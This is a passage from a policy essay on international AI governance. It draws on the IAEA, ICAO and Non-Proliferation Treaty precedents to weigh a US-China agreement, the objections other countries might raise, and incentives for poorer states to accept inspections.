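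Critics object that an international agency enforces a political bargain but cannot create one, and the IAEA's history mostly supports them. The agency received authority over all of a member's nuclear material only after Washington and Moscow had negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it had opened in 1957, more than a decade before the treaty, so it already had inspectors and working methods when the two governments reached their bargain.

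An AI agency could likewise start small by defining incidents, comparing test methods, training inspectors and running trial inspections in countries that volunteered. It could also follow the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments regulate aviation rather than inspecting every aircraft. An AI equivalent could check whether a government tests frontier models and protects their weights, without seeing the models itself. Chinese and American officials would find this less intrusive, but it would give them little assurance about secret or military projects.

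### Starting with two powers

American opposition makes a powerful global agency unlikely in the near future. The Trump administration seems to accept voluntary texts and direct deals, such as the incident channel with China, while resisting bodies in which other countries could outvote it. China supports the UN but may not accept inspections, since its own organisation asks for none.

The United States and China hold so much of the world's known compute that they can do more than any assembly to slow the most dangerous AI work, and two delegations can negotiate faster than 193. In July, experts at Brookings doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems. The main new agreement on AI incidents in September came from the meeting between Trump and Xi.

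Other countries have reasons to object to a two-power agreement. They would suffer from an AI disaster that they did nothing to cause, and some supply equipment that both powers need to build frontier models. They also depend on Washington's decisions. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models. They could see an agreement that restricted the best models as a cartel.

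Poorer countries have less leverage, but their cooperation would matter because chips and data centres can move to a country with weak rules, and a small group can run a stolen model anywhere. Governments that cannot afford hospitals or reliable electricity are unlikely to pay for inspecting computers unless they get something in return. A bargain could offer them access to safe models and help with public services and network security. Sharing the most capable models would be riskier because recipients could turn them to military use, as some did with civilian nuclear assistance.

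The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how other countries can change an agreement that two powers draft. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a wider disarmament conference in Geneva. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for stronger promises on peaceful technology and disarmament, and the final text included both. It also required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty. The nuclear powers never set a date for disarming, and other members have complained about this ever since. Countries that accept inspections under an AI treaty would be wise to ask for deadlines on whatever the United States and China promise in return.
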